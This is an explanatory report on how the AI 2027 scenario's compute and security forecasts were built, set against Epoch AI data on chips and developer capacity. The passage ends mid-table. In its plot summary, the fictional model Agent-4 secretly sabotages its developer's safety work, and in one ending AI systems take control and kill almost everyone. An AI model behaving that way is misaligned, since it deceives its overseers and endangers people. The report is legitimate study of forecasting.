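# Compute and security trends in detailed AI scenarios: how they are projected and checked

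## What is a detailed AI scenario, and why does it need figures for compute and security?

A detailed AI scenario describes one possible course of AI development, with dates and figures that readers can later check against events. It specifies what kind of company trains which system in which month, on how many chips, and who else obtains the system. Much of the story therefore depends on projections of compute and security. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Security is how well developers can guard those systems as AI becomes better at hacking.

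Unlike a detailed scenario, a probability forecast spreads the arrival of an AI milestone over many possible years. A forecaster can summarise the resulting curve by its modal year or its median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* defines the modal year as the single most likely one and the median as the date by which the milestone has a 50 per cent chance of arriving. The two can be years apart. For example, a forecaster could give 2027 a probability of 20 per cent, more than any other year, and still think the milestone will more likely than not come after 2030.

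Planners often work with a set of contrasting scenarios, usually without probabilities. Shell does this for energy, and climate researchers do it with the socio-economic pathways of the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, has written five such scenarios for AI, which differ in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated advanced development is in a few hands. In the first, "The Plateau", a shortage of data limits progress. A planner can test one policy against all five without claiming that any of them will happen.

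A detailed scenario follows one path closely, and each added detail lowers the chance that the whole account comes true. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview of August 2026, that the aim is to make the story as plausible as possible for its level of detail. Picking the most likely event at every step would not achieve that. If some drastic event has a 3 per cent chance each month, a writer who always picks the more likely branch never includes one, although the chance of at least one within two years is about 52 per cent. Lifland thinks that he and his colleagues probably left out too many such events.

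### AI 2027 and how its authors wrote it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, when it builds superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The scenario came out on 3 April 2025 with supplements that explain its numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. He is a former OpenAI researcher who wrote an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked on all parts of the story. Romeo Dean, then a computer science student at Harvard, made the compute and security forecasts, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable.

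The team drafted the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores in straight lines. From 2027 they projected faster growth, because by then AI systems in the story do much of the AI research. They warn that this part is far less certain, and that the pace could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, a form of war game, and took comments from more than 100 people.

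AI 2027 has two endings. In the "race" ending, which the team wrote first and found more plausible, OpenBrain presses on and its AI systems eventually take control and kill almost everyone. The team then wrote a "slowdown" ending from the same starting point, partly to work out what success would require and partly, Lifland told AXRP, so that readers would not think the team more certain of disaster than it was. The stated goal of AI 2027 is predictive accuracy, and it recommends neither ending, whereas AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation.

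The year in the title has caused confusion, because most of the authors expected events to run somewhat behind the story's dates. When the project began, Kokotajlo's median for the explosive phase of AI progress was 2027. By publication it had moved to 2028, as Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The story kept its dates because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year and changing them would have taken a lot of work. The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that it is faster than about four in five of the outcomes the authors had in mind.

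### The terms

Current AI models consist largely of numbers. During training, a computer sets these numbers by repeatedly feeding the model data, measuring the error and adjusting them. RAND, an American research organisation, calls all the parameters a model learns this way "weights". The weights fit in a file, and whoever copies the file has the model. Running a model, also called inference, means using the finished weights to produce output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

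Forecasters measure training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a computer. Because chips differ in speed, Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, converts them all into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the processing performance of Nvidia's H100 chip, about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, so the newer B200, at 2.5 × 10^15, counts as 2.5. Real workloads never reach a chip's peak speed. The share they do reach is the utilisation, which Dean puts at 30 or 40 per cent in most of his sums. The size of a training run is then a product:

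training compute = number of H100e × 10^15 FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds of training

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's cluster of late 2025 has the equivalent of 2.5 million H100 GPUs. At peak speed it would perform 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP in 150 days. AI 2027 projects that it could train a model with 10^28 FLOP in that time, which implies a utilisation of about 31 per cent.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that let a developer train better models with the same compute. They are harder to protect than weights. As RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes, they are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and someone can reveal some of them in a short conversation. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) compares a leak of 1 kilobyte a month, enough to convey important secrets, with 2 terabytes a month for weights. He describes this as a difference of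 about a million times, but the ratio between his figures is two billion.

### The parts of the plot that rest on compute and security

In late 2025 OpenBrain is building the largest data centres in the world, a network of campuses that has cost $100 billion so far and draws 2 gigawatts of power. It uses them for a series of models, each of which speeds up the research for the next. The periods and amounts of compute below come from Dean, and GPT-4, a real model, is included for scale.

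| Model | Training period | Training compute (FLOP) | Role in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2022 | 2 × 10^25 | None |
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 to May 2025 | 10^27 | OpenBrain's public model in late 2025 |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 to Feb 2026 | 4 × 10^27 | Makes algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026 |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 to Mar 2027 | 2 × 10^28 | Triples the pace of algorithmic progress; China steals it |
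| Agent-3 | Mar to Aug 2027 | a further 10^28 | Outperforms the best human programmers |
| Agent-4 | Aug to Dec 2027 | a further 10^28 | Outperforms every human AI researcher; works against OpenBrain |

In mid-2026, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, some 3 million H100e of smuggled, older and domestically made chips. Its leading company, the fictional DeepCent, is six months behind OpenBrain. The government begins to merge the country's AI research into a single project and sends more than 80 per cent of new chips to a Centralised Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. It also considers stealing OpenBrain's model weights. Its intelligence services think they can do this perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They can steal Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk security becoming too tight to steal it.

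China waits until February 2027 and then steals Agent-2. OpenBrain detects the transfer. In response, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team, and OpenBrain shuts down most outside connections to its data centres. The sites that take part in training must exchange weights quickly, so OpenBrain keeps the links between them open and adds monitoring and another layer of encryption. The government later requires security clearances and, in August, taps employees' communications, which exposes the last Chinese spy. American cyberattacks on DeepCent do little immediate harm because the zone is already cut off from outside networks.

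By August, China has 10 per cent of the world's compute and OpenBrain has 20 per cent. DeepCent is running the stolen Agent-2, is about two months behind, and has to train its own models from then on. In the autumn, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their safety work. A committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to stop using it, knowing that with such a short lead, a pause could put China ahead. The scenario's two endings diverge at this decision. Better security for Agent-2 or a weaker Chinese chip supply might have given OpenBrain a one-year lead, which would have made the same pause far less risky.

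### How the plot depends on the two inputs

Compute limits the size of a model. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. If a developer increases parameters and training tokens by the same factor, each grows with the square root of compute. Agent-2 takes a thousand times the compute of GPT-4, so Dean multiplies an estimated 200 billion active parameters for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by the square root of 1,000. This gives about 6 trillion parameters, which he rounds up to 10 trillion.

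Size in turn affects how many copies of the model OpenBrain can run at once. A chip must load weights from memory for each step of output, so Dean measures hardware here by memory bandwidth rather than in H100e. His imagined 2027 inference chip has 17.8 terabytes of fast memory. The 10-trillion-parameter model takes up 5 terabytes in compressed form. After a small reserve, 11 terabytes remain, enough to hold the text that 440 copies are working on. A thousand such chips can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. If OpenBrain instead spreads each instance of the model over ten chips and runs only ten copies from it, the same thousand chips run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. The story falls between these extremes, with 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027 running at 30 times human thinking speed on 6 per cent of OpenBrain's compute. These figures are rough. For the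 end of 2027, Dean's summary gives about a million copies, while his table gives 600,000.

Progress does not rise in proportion to the number of copies, because testing new ideas takes chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues equate those 200,000 copies with 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working 30 times as fast, but project algorithmic progress only four times as fast as it would be without AI help. Dean raises the share of compute for experiments from 4 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in late 2027 and keeps the share for running AI researchers at 6 per cent, since a larger workforce would take chips away from the experiments it needs. Overall progress also speeds up less than algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of ordinary AI progress to better algorithms and half to growth in compute, and AI researchers speed up only the algorithmic half. When algorithmic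 progress becomes ten times as fast in their scenario, in June 2027, overall progress is about five times as fast.

Security determines whether a rival has to build a model or can steal it. Agent-2 takes 2 × 10^28 FLOP to train. In February 2027 the Chinese zone has 2 million H100e, and at 30 per cent utilisation, training Agent-2 would occupy all of them for nearly 13 months. Stealing the model saves China that time and the research that preceded training, but China still needs compute to run the model. DeepCent has the same weights as OpenBrain had in February, but by August its research moves at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks chips. Leaked algorithmic secrets also reduce the compute that DeepCent needs for its own next model.

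Hacking ability affects both compute and security. The training that teaches Agent-1 to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker, so growth in compute brings stronger attackers as well as stronger researchers. It also brings stronger defenders. In February 2027, for example, an Agent-1 system that monitors network traffic raises the alarm. Attackers can also sabotage a rival's research directly, which makes its chips less productive. Dean projects that by December 2027 American sabotage makes DeepCent's research speed-up (how many times faster AI research goes with AI help) 40 per cent lower than it would otherwise be, while Chinese sabotage makes OpenBrain's 5 per cent lower.

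The compute and security projections are linked in the calculations as well as in the story. Beyond the point where AI systems solve every task in the hacking test he uses, Dean extrapolates their hacking ability from the research speed-up, which depends partly on compute for experiments. An error in the compute figures can therefore cause an error in the security figures.

### Which compute figures the author calls informed

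Dean labels each part of his compute forecast, and he calls the first two sections, on AI chip production and the distribution of chips among owners and users, uncertain but informed, and relatively independent of the story. This fits what Lifland told AXRP, that the team did much of the compute work early and carried the results over into the scenario. He also said they could adjust the compute numbers a bit afterwards without changing much, which suggests that the plot depends more on the rough size of the numbers than on their exact values.

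The third section covers how a leading company divides its compute among training, experiments, running copies and serving customers. Dean calls it "a best guess not an informed forecast". The last two sections cover AI research copies and training runs, costs, revenue and power. Dean labels both as informed forecasts in their headings, but in his summary he groups them with the third section as "far more conditional" on the rapid progress in the story. The summary is more accurate, because the number of copies depends on the 6 per cent share from the third section, and the size of each training run depends on the shares for training, which start at 40 per cent and fall to 20.

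Chip production and ownership can thus be compared with industry data whether or not anything like Agent-3 exists, but a count of Agent-3 copies cannot be checked until something like it does. Dean does not label the security forecast section by section. He describes the work as informed forecasting with high uncertainty, and several of its numbers draw on anonymous polls at two workshop sessions, with 30 and 10 participants.

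## Where do the data on compute trends come from?

AI companies rarely disclose how many chips they sell, own or use, or how much compute went into a model, so most of the figures that forecasters start from are outsiders' estimates. Many come from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies how AI is developing. It estimates the training compute of individual models, the world's stock of AI chips, and the capacity that each of the largest developers uses. These estimates vary in reliability because the evidence for them ranges from published technical details to a rival company's leaked memo.

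### Training compute per model

Outsiders can estimate the compute used in a training run either from the model's parameters and training tokens or from the number of chips and the length of the run. For example, Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on 16,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the run at around twice the FLOP of GPT-4, or about 4 × 10^25. That total corresponds to about 16 trillion tokens by the first method and to 72 days of training at 40 per cent utilisation by the second. Anyone who knows both the token count and the length of the run can check one estimate against the other.

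Epoch AI collects such estimates for "notable" models, meaning those that are highly cited, expensive to train, widely used, state of the art or historically important. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports 70 notable base models in 2023, only 44 of which had a value for training compute. The dataset includes only publicly known models, usually added some time after training. It covers large models better than small ones, but of at least 324 models that probably took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, only 156 met the notability criteria.

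In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing by a factor of 4.6 a year. Its later summary gives a factor of about 5 a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 6, which includes the earlier estimate. The summary lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 was still the largest known run in mid-2026.

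Developers have probably trained larger models since then, but outsiders can no longer tell how large. No public estimate of training compute appears to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) described the data on closed models as limited beyond early 2025. Without a parameter count and a token count, or a number of chips and a number of days, neither method can produce an estimate. Outsiders can still test the finished models. On the capability index in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. However, they cannot relate those scores to training compute, and a scenario that gives a FLOP figure for each model is hard to grade on that figure.

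### The world stock of AI chips

Chip makers do not regularly publish unit sales either, but those with shareholders must report revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip data explains how to estimate the number of chips sold from revenue. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI starts with quarterly revenue from AI computing products, which totalled $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It assumes that 95 to 99 per cent of this is hardware. It divides the revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's managers say when they present results, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. For the H100 and H200, which together form Nvidia's "Hopper" generation, it assumes a price of $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024.

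Nvidia has given outsiders one good opportunity to check the result. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and the equivalent of 3 million chips of the next generation, Blackwell, excluding China. (He gave 6 million for Blackwell because he counted the two dies in each chip separately.) Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. The totals differ by about 2 per cent, but the estimate falls about 7 per cent short in computing capacity because it has too few Blackwell chips, each of which counts for about 2.5 H100e. Epoch AI suspects that its Blackwell prices are a little too high or that it has assigned some revenue to the wrong generation.

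The evidence is thinner for other makers. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's results, and the price of a TPU from the cost of its components plus Broadcom's margin. For Amazon's Trainium chips it relies mainly on one company disclosure, and for Huawei's chips on other analysts' estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that most of its 90 per cent intervals span a factor of about two. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in those for Trainium. Its *Changelog* also records a bug, discovered later, that had set Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended and so made the estimated number of chips too low.

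Epoch AI has revised its estimate of growth in chip capacity twice. An older estimate was 2.3 times a year since 2019, but it covered only Nvidia chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the compute that all the main makers had sold each quarter since 2022, and found growth of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1 times. In October 2026, it revised the rate to about 2.5 times a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months. The rate fell mainly because the new trend starts later. It excludes 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, as Nvidia's new H100 reached the market. The latest rate is close to the oldest one, although it covers a wider set of chips over a shorter period.

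Capacity grows because companies buy more chips and because newer chips are faster. On 8-bit operations, Nvidia's A100 equals 0.32 H100 equivalents and its B200 equals 2.53. The A100 first shipped in June 2020 and the B200 in late 2024, so performance per chip grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. That figure is based on only two changes of generation, and progress has been uneven. The B300, which followed the B200 in mid-2025, has the same 8-bit rating.

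Price-performance, the computing power that a dollar buys, has risen more slowly. In May 2026, Epoch AI gave a historical rate of about 30 per cent a year, without an uncertainty interval. The average depends heavily on who is buying. According to Epoch AI, in the last quarter of 2025 a dollar bought 1.76 times as much performance when spent on Nvidia's GB200 as on Hopper chips, and almost 5.9 times as much when spent on Google's TPU v6e. The TPU figure reflects what Google pays its supplier, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 per cent. The historical rate also fits 2025 poorly. The largest cloud companies raised capital spending by about 70 per cent that year, which at 30 per cent better price-performance would give 2.2 times the compute, but Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock roughly tripled.

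Data centres offer a physical check on these financial estimates. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre, measured in H100e, has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This does not contradict the nine-month doubling in the total, because the largest site can grow faster than the total if companies concentrate their chips. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute.

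### The capacity each developer uses

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, so sales records do not show how many they use. The best evidence is their electrical power capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed this capacity over time: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

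To convert megawatts into H100e, Epoch AI needs to know how much power each chip takes once it is installed in a data centre. An H100 server draws 1,275 watts per chip. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.14 to include other IT equipment, such as network switches. It does the same for the GB200, the server system in which companies most often install the B200, and then combines the two according to an estimated mix of 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell chip:

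H100: 1,275 W × 1.14 ≈ 1,453 W for 1 H100e, or 688 H100e per megawatt

GB200: 1,833 W × 1.14 ≈ 2,090 W for 2.53 H100e, or 1,210 H100e per megawatt

Mix: (1.48 × 1 + 2.53) ÷ (1.48 × 1,453 W + 2,090 W) ≈ 945 H100e per megawatt

OpenAI: 1,900 MW × 945 ≈ 1.8 million H100e

The full model also includes older A100s, which provide less compute per megawatt, and it allows for errors in each input. Its median estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

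The estimate of OpenAI's computing capacity depends most on its mix of chips. If all 1,900 megawatts supplied H100s, OpenAI would have 1.3 million H100e; if they all supplied GB200s, it would have 2.3 million. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real mix, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling worldwide, with a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters for installation. An error in the sales data can therefore carry over into the estimate for OpenAI. Epoch AI also thinks it 90 per cent likely that OpenAI's gigawatt figures refer to IT power, the power drawn by computing equipment. If they include cooling and other overheads, the IT power is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7, and OpenAI's fleet could be little more than a million H100e.

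Epoch AI also estimates OpenAI's compute from its cloud spending, which was reportedly $16.3 billion in 2025. At rental prices from the time, that converts to 1.64 million H100e at the end of the year, very close to the estimate from power. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI prefers the estimates from power because OpenAI disclosed its power for specific dates, while annual spending has to be converted into a rate for the last day of the year.

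| Developer | Median, end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
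| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Its large data centres |

The Anthropic figure starts from an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. OpenAI had an interest in how that comparison looked, so Epoch AI widens the interval around the figure. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42 per cent of OpenAI's, a much lower ratio than the one for capacity. The ratios may differ because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, because it paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's, or because the two spending figures follow different accounting rules.

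Google and Meta own their chips, so the difficulty is estimating how much of their compute goes to their AI labs. For Google, Epoch AI starts with nearly 5 million H100e, assumes that 69 per cent were running at the end of 2025, and assigns 46 per cent of those to DeepMind. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI says its estimates of DeepMind's share of each half are largely guesswork. The table's intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap too much to tell which had more compute.

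OpenAI's disclosures also show that its compute has grown faster than its power capacity. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, its power capacity grew 9.5 times, while Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity grew about 17 times, or roughly fourfold each year. This implies that compute per watt rose by about a third per year.

### What the H100e unit leaves out

An H100e measures peak arithmetic speed, but forecasters measure that speed at different numerical precisions. Dean uses 16-bit operations, while Epoch AI uses 8-bit operations, of which an H100 can perform almost twice as many. The choice makes little difference to how most chips compare with an H100, because halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed of every chip. However, anyone who converts H100e back into FLOP using the wrong precision can be off by a factor of two. Newer chips can also work at 4-bit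 precision. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a B200 performs 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, about 4.5 times the H100's 8-bit peak, but it counts as about 2.5 H100e.

The unit also leaves out memory. An H200 counts as one H100e, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80 and moves data 43 per cent faster. The B300 has the same H100e rating as the B200 but about 100 gigabytes more memory. Memory matters most when a developer runs models, as in Dean's estimate of OpenBrain's AI copies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes an index, introduced in November 2026, that compares chips by arithmetic speed, memory and the links between chips. Using this index, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so a forecaster who tracked only H100e would have missed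 much of the growth.

Chips that a maker has sold may not be running yet. Makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. The delay from sale to operation can be longer than the installation time, because Nvidia can record a sale before the cloud company receives the chip, for example when it sells to a server manufacturer. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, but they make up little of the total because growth has been so fast.

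Finally, Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Meta and Google use much of their capacity to select advertisements and posts, and smaller developers and other cloud customers use a good deal of the rest. OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users. It used the other half, roughly 900,000 H100e, for research and training, and this was between 4 and 5 per cent of all the capacity that chipmakers had sold. Anyone who forecasts OpenAI's next model from the world total has to estimate each of these deductions correctly.

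### How far the trends can carry a forecast

The January 2026 trend in chip sales is based on at most 16 quarterly figures, and the October rate on only about ten. The confidence interval measures how far the figures scatter around a constant growth rate and does not allow for a change in that rate. January's interval was 2.7 to 4.1 times a year, but growth since 2024 has been about 2.5 times a year, which is below that range. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown but does not find them statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. A single supplier can also change the quarterly figures considerably. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e.

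Over one year, the choice of growth rate makes a modest difference, with the January rate of 3.3 times a year giving 43 per cent more chip capacity than the older rate of 2.3 times. Over three years, the older rate multiplies capacity by 12, the latest by 16 and the January rate by 36. A forecaster who used the January figure in early 2026 would have expected more than twice as much compute in 2029 as one who waited until October.

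The series for individual developers are shorter still. For OpenAI there are three year-end figures, which it seems to have rounded to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts. The first could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 gigawatts and the second from 0.55 to 0.65, so rounding alone means that growth in 2024 could be anywhere from 2.2 to 4.3 times. Epoch AI warns that there is too little evidence for stable trend lines. The data on training compute go back further. Growth of 4 to 6 times a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would lead to between 8 × 10^27 and 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP by mid-2027, but there is no public figure for a 2026 model to show whether the largest runs are still on that path.

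Some of the trends also cannot continue together for long. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they start at 20 per cent and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. After that they could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

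## How is the future supply of AI chips projected?

For AI 2027, Dean projected the supply of AI chips by estimating how fast each step in making them could expand. Extending a sales trend would instead assume that factories can keep up with it. He projected that the world's stock would grow by a factor of 2.25 each year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Each year, chips would deliver 1.35 times as much performance for their size, and manufacturers would produce 1.65 times as much chip area. Multiplying the two gives 2.23, which Dean rounds up to 2.25.

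### Performance for a given chip area

Newer chips are faster partly because they are larger, and a larger chip uses more of a factory's output. Dean therefore compares chips by performance per unit of area. Nvidia's B200 delivers 2.5 H100e but has twice the area of an H100. He expected the company's next generation, Rubin, to reach 6 H100e with 2.4 times the area. Performance per unit of area would then be 2.5 times the H100's after three years. That is growth of 1.36 times a year, which agrees with the historical rate of 1.35 that he takes from Epoch AI.

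The B200 already existed when Dean wrote, but his Rubin figures were projections. He attributes Rubin's gain over the B200 to a larger area (1.2 times), a newer manufacturing process (1.7 times) and other improvements (1.1 times). These multiply to 2.24, but he uses 2.4. The error hardly matters, since the yearly gain per unit of area would still be 1.33 with 2.24. Dean also assumes that the average AI chip improves as fast as Nvidia's best one, because Google and other designers depend on the same advances at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

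The forecast for 2027 is slightly above the trend. It raises average performance per unit of area from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's because AI systems help to design specialised chips that year in the AI 2027 scenario. This adjustment is based on the scenario's plot, not on industry data, and it adds 5 million H100 equivalents to the year's output.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

TSMC prints processor dies, the parts that do the arithmetic, on round slices of silicon called wafers. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that can feed the processor data fast enough. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* explains that conventional packaging cannot provide enough connections between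 the parts. A shortage of wafers, packaging or HBM limits the number of finished chips, so Dean projects that chip area will grow at the rate of the slowest-growing of the three.

Dean does not expect wafer production to limit the supply of AI chips before 2028. He estimates from TSMC's revenue and prices that the company produced 2.5 million wafers in 2023 on its two most advanced processes. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (August 2024) put its capacity at 2.2 million a year. One wafer yields about 28 working dies the size of an H100, so TSMC could have made about 70 million such dies in 2023. AI chips used about 3 per cent of that capacity. The 25 million dies that Dean projects for 2027 would use 36 per cent of the 2023 capacity, or about 20 per cent of the 2027 capacity if TSMC expands by 15 per cent a year, as he assumes.

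Later data support Dean's figures, which imply that AI chips used about 10 per cent of the world's advanced processor dies in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*, the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12 per cent that year. Dean expects a shortage of wafers to slow the growth in chip area after 2027, from 1.65 to about 1.25 times a year. That date does not follow from his own figures, because AI chips would still use only about 30 per cent of advanced wafers in 2028. How soon wafers become a limit depends on how much capacity the makers of phones and computers give up. Apple took around 90 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre production in 2023, so there is a precedent for one buyer taking nearly all of the supply.

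Packaging was a much tighter constraint, because AI chips already used most of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity and growth had to come from new production lines. Dean drew on reports that capacity had grown 2.5 times from 2023 to 2024, TSMC's plan to expand it 1.6 times a year through 2026, and the company's forecast that demand for AI chips would grow by 50 per cent a year. He judged that TSMC would beat its plan and double capacity every year. He then divided that growth rate by 1.2, because newer packaging methods are harder to manufacture, with more faulty units and more time lost to refitting production lines. The result was growth of 1.67 times a year, which he rounded to 1.65.

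Dean treats HBM the same way. Reports again suggested growth of 2.5 times in 2024, and SK Hynix, which had about 60 per cent of the market, expected demand to grow 1.6 times a year. He again assumes a doubling and divides by 1.2, this time because manufacturers were moving from stacks of 8 memory chips to stacks of 12 and 16. Epoch AI was more cautious, noting that the SK Hynix forecast probably referred to revenue, which also rises with prices, and that one analyst firm expected HBM volume to grow by only 45 per cent a year until 2028.

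The rate of 1.65 therefore rests on two judgements that nearly cancel out. Dean is more optimistic than the manufacturers about expansion, but he deducts almost the same amount for difficulty, which brings him close to their forecast of 1.6. Applying Dean's deduction to TSMC's plan would give only 1.33.

The deduction for HBM may also be too small, because newer chips carry more memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes for one die, while the GB300, a later Blackwell chip, has 288 gigabytes for two, or 1.8 times as much per die. Dean's deduction compounds to about 1.7 times over three years, so the extra memory could account for the whole deduction even if manufacturing became no harder.

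### From yearly output to a world stock

Dean converts chip area into H100e by multiplying it by the average performance per unit of area. He starts from an estimate that Nvidia shipped 1.2 million H100e in 2023 and had 60 per cent of the market, which gives a world total of 2 million. For 2024 he estimates 3 million from Nvidia and 2 million from everyone else. Average performance per unit of area in those years was below the H100's value of 1 because many buyers were still getting older or less dense designs.

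| Year | Performance per area (H100 = 1) | Area (H100-sized dies) | Product (H100e) | Published output (H100e) | Published stock, year end (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.66 | 3 million | 2.0 million | 2 million | 4 million |
| 2024 | 0.90 | 5.5 million | 5.0 million | 5 million | 8.5 million |
| 2025 | 1.22 | 9 million | 11.0 million | 11 million | 18 million |
| 2026 | 1.64 | 16 million | 26.2 million | 25 million | 40 million |
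| 2027 | 2.40 | 25 million | 60.0 million | 60 million | 100 million |

The product for 2026 is 26.2 million, and Dean publishes 25 million. He assumes that chips last about four years, so his stock figures include only about the last four years of output. The stock at the end of 2027 is the output from 2024 to 2027, which is 5 + 11 + 25 + 60 = 101 million H100e, and he rounds this to 100 million. The same sum for the end of 2026 gives 43 million, and he publishes 40 million. For the end of 2025 it gives 18 million, plus whatever remains of the 2 million H100e that he thinks existed before 2023.

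These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the growth rates. Retirement also matters little, as the total for 2027 would be 105 million if no chip ever wore out. Production in 2027 matters far more, because it accounts for 60 per cent of the projected stock. In early 2025, forecasters had good evidence about that year's production lines, some evidence about those of 2026 and almost none about those of 2027.

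### What a different packaging rate would change

Suppose that chip area grows by a factor of 1.4 or 2.0 a year from its 2024 level, and that Dean's figures for performance per unit of area still apply. The lower rate is slightly above the 1.33 that follows from TSMC's plan and Dean's deduction. The higher rate is Dean's assumed doubling of capacity without the deduction.

| Yearly growth in area | Area in 2027 (H100-sized dies) | Output in 2027 (H100e) | Stock, end of 2027 (H100e) |
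|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 15 million | 36 million | 68 million |
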